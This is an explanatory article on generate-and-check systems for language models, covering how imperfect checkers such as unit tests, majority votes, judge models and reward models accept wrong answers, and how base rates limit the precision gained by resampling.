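# Rare correct answers and imperfect checkers in generate-and-check systems

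## How generate-and-check systems work

A generate-and-check system uses a generator, now usually a large language model, to produce many candidate answers to a task, and a separate checker to choose which one to return. The checker, which many papers call a verifier, accepts, rejects or scores each answer. Developers build systems this way because a language model's output is partly random, so a later attempt can succeed where the first one failed, and because testing an answer is often easier than finding one.

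HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems, includes a task that asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns only the positive ones. A language model writes, say, 100 such functions. The system runs each function on the few inputs that come with the task and compares the results with the expected ones. It discards the functions that fail and submits one that passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reproduces a function that an older model, CodeGen-6B, wrote for this task. The function correctly drops the negative numbers, but it also cuts every remaining number down to a whole number, so that 2.7 becomes 2. It passes all the standard tests because they contain only whole numbers, and a system that relies on those tests can submit it.

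### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Each of the 100 functions is a candidate, or one answer the generator produced for a given task. To make the arithmetic easier, suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates for one task, half of them correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 4% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 450 | 50 | 500 |
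| Wrong candidates | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

The base rate, p, is the share of candidates for the task that are correct, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. It equals the generator's accuracy on a single attempt at that task. The true acceptance rate, t, is the probability that the checker accepts a correct candidate, here 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, here 20 out of 500, or 4%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 450 out of 470, or about 96%. Submitting a random accepted candidate, rather than any candidate at random, therefore raises the system's accuracy on this task from 50% to about 96%.

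Precision depends on all three of the other numbers, while t describes only how the checker treats correct candidates and f only how it treats wrong ones. It is easy to confuse f with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table the two are nearly equal (20 out of 500 against 20 out of 470), but only because the pool holds as many correct candidates as wrong ones. Papers also use the terms differently. Stroebl and colleagues often use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses it for f. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use "precision" more loosely, for how often a system can pick the correct samples out of a collection.

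Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If the candidates are independent attempts at one task, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, ten candidates give 99.9% coverage. The formula holds for a single task but gives the wrong result when p is an average over many tasks. In Iyengar's example from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in the sample 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and ten more attempts at a problem with a base rate near zero add very little.

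Filling in such a table also requires knowing which candidates are correct. For programs, researchers usually take a larger set of tests as the truth. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built one for HumanEval, called HumanEval+, which raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. Stroebl and colleagues could then treat the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the truth. If they had used the original tests for both, f would have been zero by construction. Extended tests can also contain errors, which make the measured false acceptance rate less accurate. On MBPP+, a similar extension of another Python benchmark, Stroebl and colleagues had to remove 28 tasks because every program that passed the ordinary tests failed the extended ones, mostly because of a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

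### Kinds of checker and how each accepts a wrong answer

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. They accept a wrong program if it fails only on inputs that the tests don't include. Liu and colleagues show a second case, from a HumanEval task that asks for the sorted list of elements that two lists share. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the shared elements and then converts them into a set, a data type that does not keep order. The elements happened to stay in order on the standard inputs, but not when both lists were 6, 8, 1. The problem also affects SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real issues in public software projects, which takes its tests from the code changes in which developers fixed those issues. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that these hand-written tests often accept patches that leave the issue unresolved.

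Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of those solutions failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Tests can also be inconsistent. In SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different verdicts on the same candidate from one run to the next.

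Test suites vary in strictness. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares a range of checkers on the same kind of programming task, from one that accepts every candidate, to one that uses only public tests, to one that uses both public and private tests.

Majority voting can choose an answer without running tests. The system collects the final answers of all candidates and takes the most common one, on the assumption that correct answers agree and wrong answers differ. The vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Majority voting chose a wrong answer for 24.7% of the 3,483 prompts whose 32 samples included both correct and incorrect answers. Voting also requires answers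 that a program can compare directly, such as numbers, so it is of little use for essays.

A model acting as judge reads the task and the candidate and returns a verdict. It can accept a wrong answer because the reasoning looks plausible. Iyengar analyzed publicly released verdicts by eight judge models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At the 50% base rate in the table above, such a judge would have a precision of only about 65%.

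Developers train reward models, a similar kind of checker, to give each candidate a numerical score for quality or correctness. A wrong answer passes when it shares the surface features that went with high scores in training. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes how designs have expanded to include process reward models, which score a solution's steps as well as its end, and newer checkers that write a rationale before their verdict. It also describes two methods that combine several model-based checkers and outperform a single one, but notes that the checkers share failure modes. These shared failures are usually called correlated errors. The checkers make mistakes on the same candidates, so a second checker adds less than an independent one would.

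The generator and the checker can also make the same mistake. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks, left the real requirements and the hidden tests unchanged, and had models write tests from the misleading descriptions. The models became less likely to test inputs that contradicted the false sentence, which are the inputs on which a misled program would fail. The share of tests containing such an input fell by 9.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 18.9 points for one with 32 billion. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence made little difference.

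Proof checkers come closest to a false acceptance rate of zero. A program such as Lean mechanically verifies every step of a formal proof, so any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. Lean cannot check whether that statement matches the intended problem. If a person or a model translated the problem badly, Lean will accept a valid proof of something else. Most tasks outside mathematics have no such checker.

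People check answers where no automatic test will do, and they accept wrong answers that look right. Liu and colleagues say that the ChatGPT function with the lost ordering seems correct at first glance. Even careful checking can miss errors, since the same researchers found some in HumanEval's own reference solutions. Brown and colleagues found a grade-school mathematics problem with a wrong official answer, and it was the only one of 128 grade-school problems for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

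### Accepting, ranking and training

The harm from a false acceptance depends on how the system uses its checker. The simplest use is to accept or reject each candidate individually, as in resampling. The system either draws candidates until the checker accepts one, or draws N candidates and submits an accepted one at random. The system's precision ceiling is the success rate it approaches as the number of candidates grows without limit. If the checker accepts nothing, the system can decline to answer, which counts as a failure in a benchmark but in practice may be much better than a confident error.

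Ranking compares candidates with each other. In best-of-n selection, the system draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest score. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists votes, reward models and judges among the possible sources of that score. The system submits a candidate even if all n are wrong. Even if the checker scores correct candidates higher on average, the system fails when a wrong candidate gets the highest score. Whether a checker ranks candidates or accepts and rejects them depends on the system's rule, not on the type of checker. A reward model becomes an accept-or-reject checker once a developer sets a minimum score, and a test suite can rank programs by the number of tests they pass.

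The remaining use is training. Developers train the next model on the accepted candidates (rejection sampling), or they use the checker's verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites work that uses voting instead, training a model on the majority answer among its own attempts without any outside judgement of correctness. A wrongly accepted answer causes one failure if the system only submits it, but it can affect many later tasks if a model is trained on it. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak generators paired with imperfect checkers yield training data too poor for a competitive model, but they did not train models to test this hypothesis.

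### A correct candidate must exist, and the system must choose it

Nobody grades a generate-and-check system on its pool of candidates. Users and benchmarks judge the one answer it submits. Iyengar therefore writes success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system selects it, given that it exists)

The first factor, coverage, rises predictably as the generator makes more attempts. The second depends on the checker and is not guaranteed to do so. He and colleagues measured both factors on unaltered programming tasks. Each generator wrote 64 programs per task, the system used model-written tests to help choose one, and hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The last column below shows the success rate divided by coverage.

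| Benchmark and generator | First program correct | At least one of 64 correct | Submitted program correct | Correct choice when one existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 64.5% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 83.2% | 95.3% | 86.7% | 90.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen-7B | 52.1% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen-32B | 74.5% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 94.8% |

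Selection helped in every row. Qwen-7B gained more than 23 points over its first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of newer programming problems. The two generators on HumanEval+ had almost the same coverage, but their final scores differed by about 14 points because of which programs the system selected. DeepSeek-Coder produced no correct program in 64 attempts on 5.7% of tasks. On another 21.4%, it produced at least one correct program, but the system submitted a wrong one. More attempts could recover at most the 5.7%, while a better checker could recover the rest from the same programs. These generators date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, but failures can be broken down this way for any generator. On mathematics problems, where the system had no tests to run, Brown and colleagues found a far wider gap between coverage and the share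 of chosen answers that were correct.

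## Why most accepted answers can be wrong

The generators in the table above wrote a correct program on the first attempt for more than half of their tasks. Developers also use generate-and-check systems on much harder tasks, where perhaps one candidate in a hundred or a thousand is correct and the system has to sample many times to get it. Even a checker that rarely makes a mistake can then accept more wrong answers than correct ones, because nearly all the candidates it receives are wrong.

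### The precision formula

Suppose a generator writes N candidates for one task. Of these, pN are correct, and the checker accepts tpN of them. The remaining (1 − p)N are wrong, and the checker accepts f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the general rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is that the checker accepted. The formula is easier to read in odds, which give the number of correct candidates for each wrong one. Before checking, the odds are p/(1 − p). Dividing correct acceptances by wrong ones gives the odds afterwards:

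odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Whatever the base rate, a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by the likelihood ratio t/f, where t is the fraction of correct candidates it accepts and f is the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 18. About 95% of the answers it accepts are correct if half the candidates are, but only about 2% are correct if the base rate is one in a thousand.

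| Base rate (p) | Odds before checking | Odds after acceptance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 2 to 11 | 15.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | 2 to 111 | 1.8% |

With this checker, accepted answers are more often right than wrong only if the base rate is above 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. The last row looks like this for 100,000 candidates:

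| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong candidates | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The checker is still useful because it removes 95% of the wrong candidates and raises the share of correct ones almost eighteenfold. Its rejections are very reliable, since only 10 of the 94,915 rejected candidates are correct. But a system that submitted one of the accepted candidates at random would be wrong 98% of the time. The false acceptance rate is 5% in every row of the first table, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 5% to 98%.

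### How low the false acceptance rate must be

A developer who wants a certain precision, P, can solve the formula for f:

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

If a checker accepts 90% of correct candidates (t = 0.9), then to reach 90% precision it can accept at most 10% of wrong candidates at a base rate of 0.5, 1.1% at 0.1, 0.1% at 0.01, and about 1 in 10,000 at 0.001. At a base rate of 0.001, 100 of every 100,000 candidates are correct. The checker accepts 90 of those, so it can accept only 10 of the 99,900 wrong ones. When correct candidates are rare, the permitted false-accept rate f shrinks roughly in proportion to the base rate p.

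Such a low rate is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to run the checker on about 30,000 independent candidates known to be wrong and find that it accepted none of them.

Overall accuracy, the share of all candidates the checker judges correctly, can be high even when most accepted answers are wrong. For the checker in the table, accuracy rises from 92.5% at a base rate of 0.5 to 95.0% at 0.001, while precision falls from 95% to 2%. At low base rates almost every candidate is wrong, so accuracy mostly measures how often the checker rejects wrong candidates. A checker that rejected everything would be 99.9% accurate at the lowest base rate but would never return an answer. Precision can also mislead if the developer measures it on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, because the resulting 95% applies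 only to tasks with a base rate of 0.5.

When p is unknown, the share of candidates that the checker accepts gives some indication of it. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that share is 5% if no candidate is correct and 5.085% if one in a thousand is. An acceptance rate close to f therefore means that almost everything accepted is wrong. Distinguishing one correct candidate in a thousand from none would require knowing f to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

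Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested a related prediction on mathematics problems. If a model fails repeatedly before the checker accepts a solution, the base rate is probably low and the accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. The researchers grouped problems by the number of attempts needed to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and human experts re-examined a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% wrong where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Like Stroebl and colleagues, the researchers call these shares false-positive rates. The trend fits the formula but doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate, since mistakes on harder problems may also be harder to spot. Two language models that re-examined accepted solutions found far fewer errors than the experts did,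 24% and 13% in the five-to-eight-attempt group.

### Why the two kinds of error have different costs

Precision depends on t and f only through their ratio, so halving t lowers precision as much as doubling f. But t cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a developer can gain by improving it. In the example with 100,000 candidates, raising t from 0.9 to 1 adds ten correct acceptances and raises precision from 1.8% to 2.0%. Halving f instead raises precision to 3.5%, and reducing f to zero would raise it to 100%.

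When a checker rejects a correct candidate, the generator can write another, so the main effect is that the system needs more samples. When the checker accepts a wrong candidate, the system may stop and submit it. Suppose a developer makes the checker stricter, so that it accepts only 45% of correct candidates but also only 0.5% of wrong ones. At a base rate of 0.001, the average number of samples for each correct acceptance doubles from about 1,100 to about 2,200, while precision rises from 1.8% to 8.3%. The stricter checker is a good choice if samples take little compute, although most accepted answers are still wrong.

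Extra samples don't help if the checker rejects every correct answer to a task, because t is then zero and any accepted answer is wrong. This happens with the grade-school problem that Brown and colleagues found to have a wrong official answer. It nearly happens with the CodeContests problems whose tests accept only one of several correct outputs, when the generator rarely produces that output.

An average t can hide tasks on which the checker rejects every correct candidate. A checker with an average t of 0.9 might accept 90% of the correct candidates on every task, or it might accept all of them on nine tasks and none on the tenth. More sampling recovers the missed answers only in the first case.

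### Base-rate neglect in psychology

Psychologists recognized this problem long before language models existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned the designers and users of diagnostic tests against judging a test by its hit rate alone. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) cited their warning and added that clinicians should be less confident in a rare verdict, such as "suicidal", than in a common one.

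Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, showed how strongly people neglect base rates. They gave participants short personality sketches and asked for the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse. By the odds formula, the second group's odds should have been 5.4 times the first group's for every sketch. If the first group put a sketch at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%. The average estimates were 50% and 55%. Participants used the base rates correctly when they had no sketch, but both groups answered 50% when given a sketch written to reveal nothing about the person's profession.

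Bar-Hillel studied a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The odds that the witness is right are 15/85 × 80/20, or 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about 10% of participants gave an answer near 41%. The effect persisted when the numbers or the order of the information changed. Bar-Hillel concluded that people could combine two uncertain pieces of information but left out the base rate because they thought it irrelevant to the individual case.

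Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a 1978 study that asked doctors about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. These are the same base rate and f as in the last row of the table. Even if the test detects every case, only about 2% of people who test positive have the disease. The study found that many doctors did not understand how a test's accuracy relates to the probability of disease.

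These experiments concern people's intuitions, and they don't show how often developers misread a checker's error rates.

### Intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to software that monitors computers for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations, whose logs record about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software detects both and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it produces about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, it produces about 100 a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

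The detection rate, which corresponds to t, matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor was the ability to suppress false alarms, and that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect. He found that several systems in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to his requirement.

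Axelsson's base rate was an educated guess, and he treated all intrusions as one kind. He also cautioned that nobody had shown it was impossible for detection systems to reach the standard. His main result holds despite these limits because it depends on the rough size of the base rate. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce about five false alarms for every true alarm.

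### Published research findings

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) contains the best-known use of the formula. The candidates are hypotheses, and the checker is a test of statistical significance. The true acceptance rate is the study's power, its probability of detecting a real effect. The false acceptance rate is the significance threshold, α, usually 0.05. The prior odds, which Ioannidis writes as R, are the number of true relationships for every false one among those a field tests. A significant finding is more likely true than false if power × R exceeds α.

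"Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" gives the example of a team that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when about ten really have one. With 60% power and a 5% significance threshold, the team can expect about 6 true findings and 5,000 false ones. A significant result therefore raises the probability that a variant has a real link from 1 in 10,000 to only about 12 in 10,000.

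Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. They might, for instance, try several subgroups and publish the one that worked. With u at 10%, the probability in the gene example falls from 12 to 4.4 in 10,000. He estimated that a finding from a well-run randomized trial with even prior odds would be true about 85% of the time, and one from an exploratory epidemiological study with good power and prior odds of 1 to 10 about 20%. The claim in his title depends on these assumed values of R and u, and on the judgement that most research resembles the less favourable cases.

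Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know the prior probabilities, so the argument assumes what it needs to show. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected but called the proof partly circular. In Ioannidis's calculations, the only study types whose findings reached a 50% probability of being true were those to which he had assigned a prior probability of at least 50%. Goodman and Greenland traced this to two assumptions. Ioannidis treated all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one just under 0.05, and his bias term greatly weakened the evidence from any study.

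Ioannidis (2007), in a reply again titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote that his equations work with any threshold and that, even without bias, precision is probably below 50% in most settings outside large randomized trials. He also showed that even with perfect power and no chance errors, bias keeps precision from exceeding R/(R + u), so a finding can be more likely true than false only if u is smaller than R.

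Wren's objection is weaker for generate-and-check systems, because developers can measure p on tasks with known answers, but it still applies when the system works on an unsolved problem. Goodman and Greenland's point about significance also applies to these systems. A single precision figure averages over candidates that barely passed and candidates that passed easily, and those that passed easily may deserve much more trust.

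The limit from bias applies to tests with blind spots. If only one program in 1,000 is correct, and one wrong program in 1,000 fails only on inputs that the test suite doesn't cover, precision can't exceed about 50%, even if the suite catches every other wrong program.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended the odds form of the formula as more intuitive. A positive finding from a study with 80% power and α = 0.05 multiplies the prior odds by 16, so it is more likely true than false if those odds are better than 1 to 16. Pauker also questioned whether 50% is the right standard, since a doctor may reasonably treat a serious disease at a much lower probability if the treatment carries little risk. Similarly, a precision of 15% may be good enough for a list of leads that someone will investigate further, but much too low for answers that go straight to a user.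 Further checks can also raise precision. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that several positive studies make a finding more credible if they are independent and unbiased.

### What the formula assumes

For one candidate drawn at random from one task, the precision formula follows from the definitions of p, t and f. Predicting the performance of a whole system with it requires further assumptions. Iyengar, who uses the same formula for generate-and-check systems, assumes that candidates for a given task are independent, and that all of them have the same probability of being correct and the same probability of being accepted. He lets p, t and f vary between tasks, because averages over tasks can be misleading about precision as well as coverage.

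Suppose half the tasks in a collection have a base rate of 0.5 and the other half have a base rate of 0.001, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for every task. If a developer pools all accepted candidates, about 86% are correct, because most come from the easy tasks. But a system that submits one accepted candidate per task will be right on about 95% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones, or 48% overall.

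The checker's error rates can also change with the task. In Iyengar's example, language models that judge software patches are more lenient on easy issues. The error rates can change with the generator too, since one model's mistakes may be easier to detect than another's. A value of f measured on one model's wrong answers may therefore be wrong for another model, even with the same checker.

Independence fails when a generator keeps making the same mistake. A false acceptance rate of 5% could mean that each wrong candidate has a 5% chance of passing, or that one particular wrong answer makes up 5% of the wrong candidates and passes every time. A random accepted candidate is equally likely to be correct in both cases, but in the second, running the same check again would remove none of the wrong answers that passed.

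## Resampling until an answer passes

The precision formula gives the chance that an accepted answer is correct. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but on a given task they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. The success rate therefore levels off at the checker's precision, however much compute the developer uses.

### The success formula and its ceiling

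Take one task and suppose that the candidates are independent attempts at it. On each attempt, the generator writes a correct candidate and the checker accepts it with probability a, or the checker accepts some candidate, right or wrong, with probability s:

a = tp

s = tp + f(1 − p)

With probability 1 − s the checker rejects the candidate and the system tries again. To succeed on attempt k, the system needs k − 1 rejections followed by a correct acceptance, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up over the first N attempts gives a geometric series with the sum

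S(N) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision from the previous section and doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts something within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The product therefore approaches a/s, which is the precision ceiling.

The same formula applies to a system that draws all N candidates and submits a random accepted one. Iyengar proves this by giving each candidate a random arrival time. Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is then the same as choosing the one that arrived first, as a system that stops at its first acceptance does. In his simulations on CodeContests, stopping early reached about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less of the budget.

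Suppose one candidate in a hundred is correct, and the checker accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Then the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is a = 0.009, and the probability that it is accepted at all is s = 0.0585. The chance that resampling ends with a correct answer therefore has a ceiling of a/s, or 15.4%.

| Attempts allowed (N) | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
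|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0% |

With 100 attempts, the generator would write at least one correct candidate 63% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 15% of the time. About one attempt in 20 produces a wrong candidate that the checker accepts, while about one in 111 produces a correct candidate that it accepts, so a wrong answer usually passes first. Allowing unlimited attempts would raise the 15% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

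The ceiling is easy to miss in a small trial. Iyengar shows that the success rate is at most N × f below what the same checker would achieve with f = 0. When N × f is small, the system behaves almost as if the checker never accepted a wrong answer, so a developer who extends the early part of the curve will overestimate the gains from more samples. He calibrated his formula and a power law, the curve researchers often fit to coverage, on 32 samples per task, then used both to forecast success for up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated checker, the power law's forecasts were off by 7.6 percentage points on average and the formula's by 1.9. With real tests, the formula's advantage shrank to about half a point.

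Real tests differ from task to task, which partly explains the smaller advantage. The ceiling for a whole collection is the average of its tasks' ceilings. If f is above some minimum on every task, the success rate approaches that average quickly. But if the checker never accepts a wrong answer on a task, that task's ceiling is 100%, and more attempts keep helping even if the generator needs thousands. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most of the CodeContests tasks Iyengar examined, but accepted many on a few.

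A ROC curve plots t against f as the checker's threshold changes. The ratio t/f, which sets the ceiling at a given base rate, is the slope of the line from the origin to the point for the chosen threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines how accurate resampling is on each problem, and its experiments with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems supported the theory.

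### Why a late acceptance is suspect

If a system knows the base rate of its task, it learns nothing from the number of earlier rejections. An answer from the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one from the first, both before checking and after acceptance. Rao and colleagues make the same point about mathematics problems.

The attempt number does matter when tasks differ in difficulty and the system has no way to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. In the earlier collection, half the tasks have a base rate of 0.5 and half have a base rate of 0.001. If the checker now accepts every correct candidate and, as before, 5% of wrong ones, 47.5% of the easy tasks and 95% of the hard ones still have no accepted answer after one attempt. Each rejection therefore halves the odds that the task is an easy one.

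| Attempt | Easy tasks among those still unresolved | Precision of an acceptance on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 33% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 69% |
| 5 | 6% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4% |

By the tenth attempt, almost all the easy tasks have an accepted answer, so precision is close to the 2% for hard tasks, even though the candidates and the checker are the same as on the first attempt.

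If the system stops after ten attempts, it submits a correct answer on 48.0% of all tasks and a wrong one on 22.3%. If it continues until every task has an accepted answer, the share of correct answers rises by 0.6 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by 29. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show a slight improvement. Answers accepted after many attempts also get into training data, for instance when developers sample many solutions to hard problems to build preference pairs that each contrast an accepted solution with a rejected one.

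A system can treat repeated rejections as a warning that the answer it eventually accepts may be wrong. It needs to know how often answers accepted on the first, second or tenth attempt were right on earlier tasks of the same kind, but not the base rate for the new task. The warning is weaker when most tasks are about equally hard, because the number of rejections then gives little information about how hard the new task is.

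### Weak models and a single GPT-4o sample

Stroebl and colleagues released the main experimental study of resampling as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. Developers had some reason to hope so, since small models are much cheaper to run and coverage keeps rising with the number of attempts.

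The researchers used HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and a range of models, from Vicuna-7B and CodeGen to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. On HumanEval+ they had at least 200 programs per task from each model, and 1,000 from Command Light, a small model from Cohere. On MBPP+ they had at least 50. Many of the older models' programs came from the collection Liu and colleagues had released. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests determined whether a program was actually correct. The researchers removed the MBPP+ tasks with faulty extended tests, as well as any task on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The checker therefore never rejected a correct program, so t was 1. This left 150 tasks from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

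For each model and task, they calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests were actually correct. The model's precision ceiling is the average of these shares over the tasks.

Models with lower single-sample accuracy also had lower ceilings. The relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks and held across several model families. Some of the weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, so even with unlimited attempts filtered by a test suite, they would solve fewer tasks than GPT-4o does with one attempt and no tests.

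The ceilings are least certain for the weakest models. When none of a model's programs passed the tests on a task, the researchers could not measure precision for that task, so they calculated bounds by assuming it was either 0 or 1. Command Light still had no passing program on a substantial fraction of tasks after 1,000 attempts, so its bounds are far apart.

Poor tests account for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. The link between a model's accuracy and its ceiling was stronger on these tasks than on the whole set. With good tests for the task, a weak model can therefore get much further by resampling, although it may need a great many attempts.

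Stroebl and colleagues also read ten randomly chosen programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Some had faulty logic. One task was to find the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list, and GPT-3.5's function dropped the minus sign when the answer was negative. Other programs failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or ran too slowly on large inputs. It was debatable whether some programs were wrong. One task doesn't specify what should happen when the input list is empty, but the extended tests reject a program that reports an error instead of returning an empty list.

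The wrongly accepted programs also had worse style. The researchers asked models to follow rules for naming variables, limiting line length and commenting on each line. Across all models and all four measures, programs that passed only the original tests followed these rules less often than correct programs did. A developer might be able to use poor style as a warning sign, but the researchers did not test whether filtering on style would improve precision.

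### When submitting an answer pays

For a user, a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer, particularly if a bug in a program opens a security hole.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs C, and submitting nothing is worth 0. An answer that is correct with probability P then has an expected value of P − (1 − P)C. This is positive only if

P > C/(1 + C)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a correct one, precision has to exceed 50%. If the penalty is four times that value, precision has to exceed 80%. Equivalently, submitting is worthwhile if C is smaller than the odds that the accepted answer is correct. In the example with a ceiling of 15.4%, those odds are 2 to 11, so the penalty has to be less than about 0.18 times the value of a correct answer. If submitting nothing also has a penalty, D, perhaps because a person must then write the program, the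 required precision falls to (C − D)/(1 + C).

Ignoring the cost of compute, the rule also determines when to stop sampling. On a task with a known base rate, every acceptance has the same precision, so the system should either continue until something passes or not start. An intermediate limit on attempts can be best only because tasks differ in difficulty and precision falls with each attempt. The system should stop after the last attempt on which precision exceeds C/(1 + C).

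Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval+ with 200 programs per task. They replayed the programs in 1,000 random orders and stopped each run at the first program to pass the original tests. A correct program scored 1, and a wrong one lost a penalty that they set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. A run scored 0 if nothing passed within the attempt limit. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts. According to the abstract of the conference version, the best number of attempts is often fewer than ten.

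These limits are low even though the researchers treated compute as free, but they depend on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, another attempt can never lower the expected score, and the curve flattens without turning down.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The best number of attempts was therefore much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

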